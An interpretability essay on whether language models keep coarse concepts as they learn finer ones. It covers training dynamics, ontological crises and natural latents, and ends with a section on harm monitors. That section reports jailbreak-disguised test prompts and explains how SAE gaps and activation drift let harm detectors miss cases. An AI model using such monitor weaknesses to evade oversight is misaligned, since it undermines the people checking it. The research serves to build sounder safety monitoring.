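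The latents' directions were much less stable. Most turned so sharply at around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. After that they rotated slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. A linear probe trained before step 1,000 would therefore probably fail on a later checkpoint even if the model still represented the concept, so a fair test requires training a new probe at each checkpoint.

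Ge and colleagues did this for a crosscoder with 6,144 latents. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether each latent would fire. The longer a latent's direction was, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoder's encoder takes in all the checkpoints together, so a latent can fire on an early checkpoint's token because of information that only a later checkpoint has. The probes show that direction length still tracks what each checkpoint represents by itself.

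The abstract of *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Features emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. One per cent of Pythia's training is about 1,430 steps, so this period includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. The study also identifies about 50 features with stable histories and finds that the rest of the model's representations are organised around them.

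Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each latent in a crosscoder for Pythia-160M contributed to the choice of verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns became important first during training. Later, three latents that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or its end, were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of latents was enough to disrupt the model's performance. The model thus kept the ability while the latents supporting it changed, so a latent can lose its influence without the model losing the distinction.

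### When one concept passes through several latents

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a different method called SAE-Track. They trained an SAE on the first checkpoint, then started each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous SAE's weights. Each latent therefore keeps its number, so a researcher can read the passages that activate it at every stage.

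In a sample of 256 latents from Pythia-410M, they distinguished three patterns:

- *maintaining*, where a latent for a token such as "century" stays the same;
- *shifting*, where a latent for one token comes to represent another token or a broader concept;
- *grouping*, where a latent that fired on unrelated passages settles on a token or a concept.

The method is biased towards finding continuity, because each SAE inherits its latents from the previous one and needs only brief further training. Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall course of development. This rules out the order of training as the cause, but not inheritance, which happens in both directions.

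They also used a second measure that depends less on inheritance. For each latent, they took the 25 passages that activated it most at the end of training. At every earlier checkpoint, they measured how similar the activations for those passages were to one another and subtracted the average similarity of random passages. The score was high from the start for latents that represent single tokens, but began lower and rose gradually for broader concepts. Like Ge and colleagues, they found that a latent's direction kept moving after its meaning had settled.

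One of their examples looks like the first half of a split. At the first checkpoint, a latent fired on the word "firm" in any sense. Three of the six passages they print for that stage concern companies, and the other three use the word to mean solid or resolute, as in "issued a firm threat". At an intermediate stage, two of the six still use that second meaning. By the end, all six concern companies.

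Whether this is refinement depends on what happened to the other sense of "firm". If another latent now represents it, the word can still be recovered with a short rule, which is that either latent is active. The model may also still have a direction for the word itself, which the latent no longer shows because of absorption. A probe for the word, trained on one sense and tested on the other, could distinguish between these possibilities. Xu and colleagues say the latent lost the less prominent meanings, but their example doesn't show that the model lost them.

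Ge and colleagues found a related pattern they call temporal feature splitting. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had three latents that fired on long stretches of repeated text. Each existed during a different period of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly. Taken at face value, this means the model twice discarded the concept and learned a new one.

Changing the dictionary size pointed to another explanation. Ge and colleagues searched crosscoders with 6,144 to 98,304 latents for directions similar to one of the three. After step 2,000, each checkpoint had almost exactly one such latent at every dictionary size, but the total number over all of training grew with dictionary size. A small dictionary used the same latent for longer, while a large one had room for a new latent whenever the firing pattern changed slightly.

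**A larger dictionary can therefore make a surviving concept look like a series of replacements.** Ge and colleagues saw this only rarely, mostly among latents that fire often. They suggest that features may become more specialised by refining the conditions under which they fire. If so, each new version replaces the previous one, whereas in the textbook case of refinement, "dog" remains when "collie" appears.

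### Broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) predicts the textbook case. It analyses networks with several layers of weights but no nonlinear step such as ReLU. These networks can compute only linear functions, but they learn in stages that can be worked out exactly.

Suppose a network with two layers of weights learns the properties of a collie, a poodle, an oak and a pine. All four grow, the dogs move, the trees have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own. The table of properties breaks down into independent distinctions, each with a strength $s$, its singular value. What all four have in common has strength $\sqrt7\approx2.65$. The distinction between dogs and trees has strength $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, and those between the two dogs and between the two trees each have strength 1.

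If the network starts with very small weights and sees each item equally often, the strength $a$ with which it has learned a distinction follows

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. At first $a$ hardly changes. Then it rises steeply and levels off at $s$. From a starting value $a_0$, it takes

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\Big)$$

to get halfway. With $a_0=0.001$, that is about $1.5\tau$ for what all four share, $2.2\tau$ for dogs against trees, and $3.5\tau$ for collies against poodles.

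The network therefore separates dogs from trees before it separates one dog from another, which is called *progressive differentiation*. Between these two stages, it treats the dogs as identical and assigns each half of the collie's special property and half of the poodle's. When it later learns to tell the dogs apart, the distinction between dogs and trees stays at full strength. This is refinement by all three tests, since the coarse distinction is recoverable, has its own direction and still affects the output.

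That result depends on strong assumptions. In this theory, distinctions develop independently, so learning a fine one can't push out a coarse one. Real language models have nonlinear steps and must fit more features than dimensions, so their features can interfere. The theory still suggests why coarse distinctions might last. As long as a distinction helps the network fit the data, weakening it increases the network's errors, and further training restores it.

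The theory orders distinctions by how much they help to predict the output, regardless of how general they are, so this order need not contradict the results from Pythia, where narrow detectors came first. In language, the current token alone is a strong guide to the next one. Ge and colleagues found that early training almost exclusively fits how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. The theory would also put the frequencies of single tokens first, because they apply to every input, like the property that all four things grow. A detector for one common token could then form before a detector for a grammatical class because it reduces error sooner, even though its meaning is narrower.

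### Grokking as replacement

The clearest case of a model discarding what it had learned is a small network trained on arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 60 plus 70 gives 17. The model was trained on 30 per cent of all possible pairs, and it soon answered those correctly but failed on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent, an effect known as *grokking*.

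The network first memorised the training pairs. By the end of training, it represented numbers as angles on circles and added them by rotation. Nanda and colleagues found that this second method had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorisation. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, so once the general method worked, training removed the memorised answers that were no longer needed. The jump in accuracy came with this removal.

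Adding modulo 113 reproduces every memorised answer, so the conditional entropy of the old answers given the new method is zero. But the mechanism that stored those answers is gone and no longer contributes to the output, so by the test of use, the new method has replaced it.

A general rule replaced a list with one entry per pair, which is the most fine-grained description possible. Pythia's detectors for word endings also changed from specific to general, so neither case shows a model discarding a coarse concept because it has learned finer ones. Grokking shows, however, that training can remove something that once worked if keeping it hurts the training objective more than it helps.

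### Comparing smaller and larger models

A larger model usually learns more than a smaller one from the same text. Researchers can ask whether the larger model has the smaller one's concepts as well as its own, but not whether it kept or lost them, because the two models are trained separately.

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used SAEs to look for categories of meaning across training checkpoints, layers and model sizes. They report thresholds in both training time and model size at which features emerge. This supports an analogy between a larger model and one trained for longer, but only in how new concepts appear.

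Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared existing SAEs for Pythia-70M with those for Pythia-160M, and SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with those for Gemma-2-9B. They ran the same text through both models and paired each latent in one with the latent in the other whose activity was most correlated with its own. They discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs that had no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the pairs remained, typically about 20 per cent.

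For those pairs, they tested whether the directions were arranged similarly in the two models. They couldn't compare directions one by one, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinate systems. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate across the paired latents, and averages the best correlations. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they shuffled the pairs.

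They also tested latents for particular subjects, with these results for middle layers of the two Pythia models.

| Subject | Pairs of latents | SVCCA score | Score with shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Models of different sizes therefore arrange a good part of their concepts in similar ways, though the similarity is looser than the score of 0.70 implies. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, gave only 0.195 for the same two Gemma layers. That was still far above its value for shuffled pairs.

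The match rate of about 20 per cent is weak evidence of how many concepts a larger model keeps, because Paulo and Belrose, using a different test, found match rates of only 30 to 42 per cent between SAEs trained on the same model. Lan and colleagues also had to measure correlations on small samples. For Gemma they used 22,500 tokens, in which a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice.

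Their last filter also removes much of the evidence about splitting. If a larger model divided a smaller model's concept into several, its latents for the parts would all tend to have the same partner in the smaller model. When Lan and colleagues included such pairs, the scores were slightly lower, but those scores measure the overall arrangement and don't show which concepts had divided. Each comparison also used the same dictionary size for both models, so a richer model had no more latents to represent its extra detail.

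Crosscoders could avoid some of these problems, but two 2026 studies that extend them to different architectures show a new one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token. The crosscoder classed 18,940 latents as shared and only 910 as specific to the mixture-of-experts model, but many of the shared latents had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models, and some had opposite ones. The paper concludes that a standard crosscoder overestimates what very different models share.

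Perpendicular directions are weak evidence for that conclusion if the models were trained separately, because the same concept could then have any direction in either model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) avoids this problem with a behavioural test. It learns a map from one model's activations to the other's, uses it to transfer a latent's direction, and checks whether adding that direction changes the second model's behaviour in the same way. A concept that only one model has should transfer poorly. The test shows whether the second model can use a coarse concept, but not whether that concept has divided.

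### When a shared concept looks new

The main objection to the crosscoder results is that the L1 sparsity penalty can make a concept look specific to one model when both have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways this can happen in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, where they compared Gemma-2-2B with the version Google had trained further to hold conversations.

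They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.2 units to the base model's. If the crosscoder contributes $u$ units to its reconstruction of the base model, the part of the loss that depends on $u$ is

$$(0.2-u)^2+\lambda u .$$

With $\lambda=0.4$, this is smallest at $u=0$. The same calculation for the chat model gives 0.8 units. The latent therefore has no direction in the base model and counts as specific to the chat model, although the base model represents the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

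The second is *latent decoupling*. If a concept is equally strong in both models, one shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when it fires at strength 1. Two separate latents, one for each model, give the same reconstruction and also have a total penalty of 2. The loss is the same either way, so a concept common to both models may appear once as lost and once as new. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

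To detect such cases, they developed *latent scaling*. It ignores the latent's direction in the base model and asks how well its direction in the chat model, multiplied by some factor $\beta$, accounts for the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\sum_x\lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}}-x^{\text{base}}\rVert_2^2 .$$

They divide this by the corresponding factor for the chat model. In the example of complete shrinkage, the factors are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the ratio is 0.2, the true relative strength. A ratio near zero indicates a concept that really is specific to the chat model. Applying the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error also shows which of the two faults occurred.

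Most of the 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. Minder and colleagues propose replacing the L1 penalty with the Batch TopK rule, which doesn't penalize length and so doesn't push weak directions to zero. The rule also limits how many latents can be active, and two separate latents take up two of those places where a shared one takes up one. Most of the latents that the Batch TopK crosscoder classed as specific to the chat model passed the test.

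They confirmed this by adding groups of latents to the base model's activations, running the rest of the chat model on the result, and measuring how much closer its predictions came to the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 latents ranked as most specific to the chat model in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of a reply, and the bottom half closed only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking by length did not pick out the latents that mattered.

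This objection affects the studies of training to different degrees. Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, and their effect measure doesn't avoid the problem, because a latent whose direction has shrunk to zero at some checkpoint has no effect there either. Some of the apparent fading of word-ending detectors may therefore be an artefact. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, but it too adds up over checkpoints and depends on length. Both faults make concepts look less lasting than they are, so the long lifetimes that Ge and colleagues found are more secure than any count of latents that vanish. The opposite error, as reported for the mixture-of-experts model, is most likely around step 1,000, when the activations change most.

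Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Each latent has a single pattern of firing for all the models compared. If further training widened a model's concept of harm to include new cases, the wider concept could appear as a new latent and the old one as lost. The BatchTopK crosscoder found several chat-specific latents for refusal, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for unethical content based on stereotypes. These could be new concepts, or subdivisions of a concept of harm that the base model already had.

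### Recoverable, represented and used

The studies test different strengths of survival, and the evidence for each comes with its own gap.

| Strength | Closest evidence from a changing model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | The latent for "firm" keeps one sense of the word (Xu and colleagues) | Whether a short rule over the later latents recovers the earlier concept |
| Represented | Most latents that form during training last nearly to the end, and probes at each checkpoint support the measure (Ge and colleagues) | Whether this holds for coarse concepts whose subtypes the model learns later |
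| Used | Detectors for endings lose influence on agreement as grammatical classes gain it (Bayazit and colleagues) | Whether the older detectors still matter for other tasks, and how much of the loss is an artefact |

The evidence is strongest that models continue to represent their earlier concepts. After large changes in the first 1 per cent of training, Pythia models mostly keep the features they form, even as the features' directions rotate. Finer concepts are therefore unlikely to replace coarse ones wholesale in these models. This doesn't establish that they refine them, because the researchers tracked latents in general and did not single out broad concepts that later acquired subtypes.

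One could test this directly by running the probe and subtraction tests described earlier for base64 on a coarse concept, such as "dog", at each checkpoint. If both tests were still positive for every breed after the model had learned to tell the breeds apart, then the model would still both represent and use the coarse concept.

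## Why might coarse concepts survive, and what does a goal stated in one need?

Suppose programmers tell an artificial agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, defining temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the definition would then no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011) used this example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* to describe an *ontological crisis*. This happens when an agent changes its ontology, or model of the world, while its goal still refers to the old one. People can have such crises too, and AI Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on it.

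Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the inputs stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. The programmers care about the room, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. So the goal has to be about the world, and it needs translating whenever the model changes.

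### De Blanc's map between models

Let $O_0$ be the set of states in the old model and $O_1$ the set in the new one. The goal is a utility function $U$ that assigns a number to each state in $O_0$. De Blanc looked for a map $\varphi$ from $O_1$ to $O_0$. The agent can then value each new state by the old state it corresponds to, which gives the utility function $U\circ\varphi$. If the map is probabilistic, the value of a new state is the probability-weighted average of $U$ over the old states it may correspond to.

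If the new states only subdivide the old ones, as breeds subdivide "dog", the map sends collies and poodles to "dog" and the goal carries over exactly. If a new state overlaps two old ones, it has no single counterpart, so a goal that distinguishes between those two carries over only approximately.

To choose $\varphi$ automatically, de Blanc added a second map $\psi$ in the other direction and measured how well each model could stand in for the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the two models' tables of transition probabilities for an action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be their tables of what the agent's sensors report in each state. Predicting with the old model means translating the new state into an old one, applying the old table and translating the result back. The best maps minimise

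$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\Vert\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\Vert\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\Vert\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\Vert\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best map from ten runs of a computer search, with the values it gives to the original goal and to a different goal, standing in the old third location.

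| New location | Old location it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each | 0 | about ½ |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The ends match because the sensors distinguish them in both models. The new middle location matches nothing in the old model. This doesn't affect an agent that wants to reach the right end, but it leaves the other goal partly undefined.

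De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also returns the best available match even if no good one exists.

In an informal typology listed on the AI Alignment Forum, Stuart Armstrong rated the dangers that might follow if the translation fails. An AI that can no longer make any sense of the world poses no danger, though he thought this outcome very unlikely. If the crisis scrambles the AI's goal so badly that its actions make no difference to the goal, the danger is low. A scrambled goal that the AI can still pursue is very dangerous, though people may notice the change. Armstrong rated the old goal plus a lot of noise as the most dangerous outcome, because the change is hard to detect. A little noise is slightly less dangerous, since some built-in precautions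 might still work. His low rating for a goal that the AI can't influence is debatable, because such an AI might still gather resources in case it turned out to have some influence.

A goal tied to a latent affected by absorption, such as the "starts with S" latent in Gemma, would resemble the noisy cases, because most tests would not reveal the gaps.

### When two learners must share a concept

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept is guaranteed to survive translation between two learners. Their "latents" are unobserved variables in a probabilistic model, such as the temperature of a gas, not units of an SAE.

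Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which might be the detailed states of two distant regions of the gas. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *mediation*: for someone who knows $\Lambda$, neither observation gives any further information about the other;
- *redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

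Temperature roughly meets both conditions. The essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that one can reconstruct the variable after leaving out any single part. This suits a concept such as "dog". A single dog may have three legs, so it can't show that dogs usually have four, but the general properties of dogs hardly depend on any one animal.

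Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable meets the mediation condition and Alice's meets the redundancy condition, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. Anything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common must go through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is something they have in common. Redundancy is also necessary if the guarantee is to hold for every variable Bob could use that meets the mediation condition. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, since each meets that condition trivially, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each.

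The result also holds approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The coarse concept is whether the first batch was mostly heads, and the fine one is the coin's exact bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether the first was mostly heads. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the coarse concept, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. This uncertainty is the conditional entropy used in the earlier test for recoverability.

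A coarse concept doesn't have to be a natural latent to get this protection. Suppose a quarter of texts are about algebra, a quarter are about geometry and half are fiction, and you can tell which from either half of a text. "Mathematics" fails the mediation condition, because the two halves of a mathematical text also share a narrower topic. But you can tell from either half that the text is mathematics, so any set of finer concepts that accounts for everything the halves share must determine whether the text is mathematics, which counts as refinement by the standard of recoverability.

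The conditions don't always hold. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows that three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent. The bias meets the mediation condition, but it can't be determined from a single flip, and conditioning on what can be learned from a single flip doesn't make the flips independent. Whether a latent is natural also depends on the choice of parts. Two pistons that push against each other share a pressure but may have different temperatures, so only pressure is natural across the pair.

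Changes in the world can also change which variables are natural. In a standard model of a magnet, distant regions share an overall direction only when neighbouring atoms interact strongly. If the interaction weakens, that direction disappears, and a goal stated in terms of it no longer refers to anything, even if the learner's concepts haven't changed.

The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is probably the most serious limitation. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes exact agreement about the two observations. A learner that acquires finer concepts usually does so because they improve its predictions, so the guarantee covers only the parts of the world where its predictions did not improve. Even there, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's concepts determine Alice's, through a rule that may be long and that Bob may never use.

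Wentworth and Lorell also suggest, without proving it, that many learners will arrive at natural latents on their own. A natural latent helps a learner with limited memory because it is the smallest summary that links the learner's observations, and it helps a learner with unreliable inputs because it tracks information that many inputs share. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* adds an argument from language. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so learning an arbitrary yes-or-no classification of such images would take about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples. People learn "dog" from a handful, so they must already have had a short list of candidate concepts. Since they agree on the word's meaning after seeing different dogs, those candidates are probably concepts that people can recover from almost any sample.

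### The case for alien concepts

Capable AI systems might instead develop concepts that people don't have. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect this of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the human way may reflect human needs and senses. Some tasks may have more useful concepts than the ones people use. And if the true structure of the world is very unlike human descriptions of it, better models will differ more from those descriptions. The need to save computation limits this to some extent, since classical mechanics predicts a cannonball's path with much less computation than quantum mechanics does. According to the essay, this limit should matter less as systems become more capable.

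Some concepts will probably change more than others. Concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, will probably survive once a system has learned them, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than to use the features people use. Physics has replaced its basic concepts since the ancient Greeks, while "dog" has changed little. Theoretical concepts are therefore more likely to become alien. So are specialised ones like "pawn", which nobody would invent without the game of chess.

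The concepts of harm, honesty and consent depend on human practices, as "pawn" does, so the argument for "dog" doesn't clearly cover them. But language models learn to predict what people write, and people often write about them, so keeping these concepts should help the models predict text.

Coarse concepts might survive because different learners converge on them. Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between neural networks as a sign of this convergence. But those networks learned mostly from text and images that people made, so the similarities may come from the data rather than the structure of the world. A system trained mainly on measurements from physics experiments would be a better test.

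### What splitting adds to either side

Two dictionaries for one model resemble Alice and Bob in that they describe the same activations with different units. But SAE training rewards sparse reconstruction and doesn't require the latents to make any two observations independent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a larger dictionary preserves a smaller one's concepts.

Redundancy may help predict which coarse concepts are at risk. Either half of a long text usually reveals its language and subject, but little besides the word "short" itself reveals that it starts with S. If redundancy protects coarse concepts, short rules should recover languages and subjects from large dictionaries more reliably than first letters. The broad astrophysics latents that remained alongside narrower ones fit this prediction, but those dictionaries described whole abstracts, so they offer no comparison with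 concepts tied to a single token.

Splitting is also weak evidence for alien concepts. Some latents match no familiar category, such as the one that fires on "st" anywhere in a token. But such categories can come from the SAE rather than the model, and many latents don't reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Researchers also tend to report the latents they can name, so a dictionary could contain an alien concept that no one has described.

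### Monitoring for harmful intent

For a model to pursue a goal stated in terms of a coarse concept such as harm, its behaviour has to depend on that concept. Monitoring requires less, because a monitor can work as long as people can read the concept from the activations, even if the model never uses the concept itself.

A monitor that relies on one broad latent will miss any cases where absorption stops that latent from firing. Adding up the narrower latents can catch those cases, but it will miss any kind of harm that has no latent. As in the base64 example, a linear probe can detect even a kind of harm it wasn't trained on if all kinds share a component.

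In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAE-based monitors and linear probes detect prompts in which a user wants something harmful. Both used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with *jailbreaks*, texts designed to get past a model's safety training, such as instructions to play a role. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only for the text's word count.

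Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent transformations absent from training. They expected the SAE to do best on these unfamiliar prompts, because a monitor built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe did better than the SAE latents. Its AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. Combining about 20 latents worked almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

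Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so it could use everything the dictionary had captured. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the activations themselves on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Absorption alone wouldn't cause this loss, because an absorbing latent still contributes the broad concept's direction to the reconstruction. The SAE must have left out information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, and summing narrower latents can't recover it.

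Smith and colleagues suggest that the probe may combine many concepts, or that Gemma may have a single concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. The probe's success doesn't show which is true. The probe worked on disguises it hadn't seen, which is some evidence of a shared component. But the researchers split the data by source and disguise. A stricter test would withhold a whole kind of harm, such as every request about weapons.

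The SAE also helped the probe indirectly. Its latents showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and the researchers removed such clues before training either kind of monitor. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

Other tasks gave similar results. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAE-based probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. They could also find misleading patterns in datasets without using an SAE. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that we would also expect such results if SAEs faithfully captured the model's own concepts but people wanted different ones. Another objection there is that a concept may have a few clean latents at a layer other than the one tested,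 which would put sparse SAE probes at a disadvantage.

### The same direction with different cases

A monitor can also fail after further training even if the concept's direction stays the same. Suppose a detector for harm uses a direction $p$ and a threshold $t$. It flags a request $x$ when

$$p\cdot h(x)>t,$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation. Further training can change $h(x)$ for individual requests without changing $p$.

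Say the detector flags 100 out of 1,000 requests. After further training, 50 of those fall below the threshold and 50 others rise above it. The direction, the threshold and the number of flagged requests are all the same as before. But only half of the flagged requests now belong to the old concept $C$, and so do 50 of the 900 unflagged ones. If $F$ records which requests the detector now flags, then

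$$H(C\mid F)=0.1\times1+0.9\times0.310\approx0.379\text{ bits},$$

which is 81 per cent of the original 0.469. Most of the information about which requests the old concept covered is gone.

Feature splitting can't reveal such a shift, because enlarging a dictionary doesn't change any $h(x)$. Comparing decoder directions between checkpoints would also miss it, because the directions match. In a crosscoder, the shift could look like one concept disappearing and another appearing.

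A more direct check is to run the detector on a fixed set of human-labelled requests at each checkpoint and list those whose classification changes. Some changes may be improvements, as when a model learns to recognise disguised requests. Only a comparison with the labels can show whether a change is an improvement or a drift away from what people meant. For requests that nobody has labelled, or on which people disagree, the activations can show that the concept now covers different cases, but not whether it should.
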